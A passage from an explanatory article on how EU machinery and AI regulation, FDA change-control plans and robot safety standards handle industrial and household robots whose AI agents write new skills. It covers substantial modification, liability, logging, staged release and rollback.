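- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The wet-bottle grip probably doesn't count as a substantial change, because it needs no new guard. Suppose instead that the arm learns to open a drawer of knives, a skill the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. If the company then has to install a light barrier and connect it to the stop system, the change very likely is substantial.

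If a robot learns to hand over a knife blade-first, the new skill creates a serious hazard that no guard or stronger base would fix. Because of the last condition, the change might not count as a substantial modification, although it could still break the rule against hazardous changes.

The definition also doesn't specify how detailed a manufacturer's plan must be for a change to count as foreseen. A manufacturer could state in its documents that the robot will write new skills, and then argue that it had foreseen all of them. But under the recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates, so it seems reasonable to treat a change as foreseen only if the manufacturer has assessed the risks of that kind of change. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* reports that guidance on substantial modification was still in preparation in April 2026.

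Responsibility is also hard to assign if the robot's own agent made the change. The law places the duties on the "natural or legal person" who makes the modification, and an agent is neither. The responsible person might be the manufacturer that supplied the agent or the company that let it run. A private owner who modifies a machine for personal use doesn't become its manufacturer, so a household robot could change substantially without its owner having to assess it again.

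### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a more explicit rule for systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

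In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved the Machinery Regulation to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Machinery Regulation alone will contain the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery.

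The Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that the requirements must reflect. It includes the rules on risk management, human oversight and feedback loops, but not Article 43, which contains the explicit rule for changes planned in advance. That rule may therefore not carry over, and manufacturers would then have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation's definition.

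The gap in outside assessment may also carry over to the new requirements, which will apply to AI that Article 6(1) of the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026) list safety components of products as one of the main categories for robots. Mahler explains that AI in a machine is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the machine or component needs an outside assessment. A grasping skill without a safety function would then be subject to neither the compulsory assessment nor the additional AI requirements.

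### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise certain future changes to a device when it authorises the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan.

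The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan for changing a device contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The device must also keep its intended use. A plan that allowed an agent to "write any skill that improves results" would be too vague, because nobody could assess the risks of skills without knowing what they might do.

A plan could cover a narrower form of skill learning. If Jin and colleagues' system ever became a medical device, the plan might allow its manufacturer to retrain the cutting policy on more recordings, with the same instrument and force limit. Each new version would have to pass a fixed number of trials on fresh test material, including transparent strands. Adding a skill for stitching the wound closed would require a separate application.

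The same idea could help with industrial arms, though this is a proposal by analogy, because the FDA's plans have no legal force for factory robots. For the bottle arm, a plan could let the agent change the height and angle of the grip for closed bottles under 1 kg, but not the force limit, the verifier or the list of objects. The approver would judge these limits and the admission test instead of reading every program. The test would need fresh cases for each round.

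International standards offer less help with learning. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. The biggest changes concern clearer requirements for safety functions, robots that work close to people, and cybersecurity. These help with checking a fixed force limit or a stop function, but they don't provide a procedure for approving a robot that writes its own skills. The second part of the standard covers complete applications, including the tools and workpieces, so a new skill can change what the risk assessment has to cover even if the arm stays the same.

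### Records, staged release and rollback

Anyone investigating a broken bottle or an injured hand needs to know which skills the robot was running at the time. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration. A log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

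These duties are stricter for safety software than for ordinary skills. The five-year log covers the program that stops the arm near a hand, but it may not cover the wet-bottle grip. A company would do better to keep the same record for both. For each version, it should record which tests and verifier were used to approve it, what limits were in force, who approved it, and which robots used it and when.

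Access to the records could also be a problem. The regulation requires the safety-decision data and the version log only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to authorities. Mahler points out that the decision data could also help establish who is responsible for an accident, but that people seeking compensation may struggle to get the data.

The regulation doesn't require a company to try a new skill on a few robots first, but doing so can prevent many failures. Suppose a skill has a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts. Fifty admission trials would almost certainly miss it. If 100 robots each pack 1,000 bottles a day, releasing the skill to all of them would cause about 70 failures in a week. Releasing it to only five robots for that week would cause three or four, with a 97% chance of at least one.

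That works well for dropped bottles, but a company can't use injuries in the first group to decide whether a skill is safe. It would have to look for earlier signs, such as near misses or repeated interventions by the safety filter. The first five robots should also work in different conditions.

A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if the machine endangers people. The law doesn't prescribe a rollback, but restoring the previous version of the faulty skill, and of any skills adapted to it, is often the quickest correction. The company should decide in advance which events trigger a rollback and who can order one without waiting for the next weekly review. It also has to check every robot afterwards, because one that was switched off during the rollback may start up again with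 the faulty skill.
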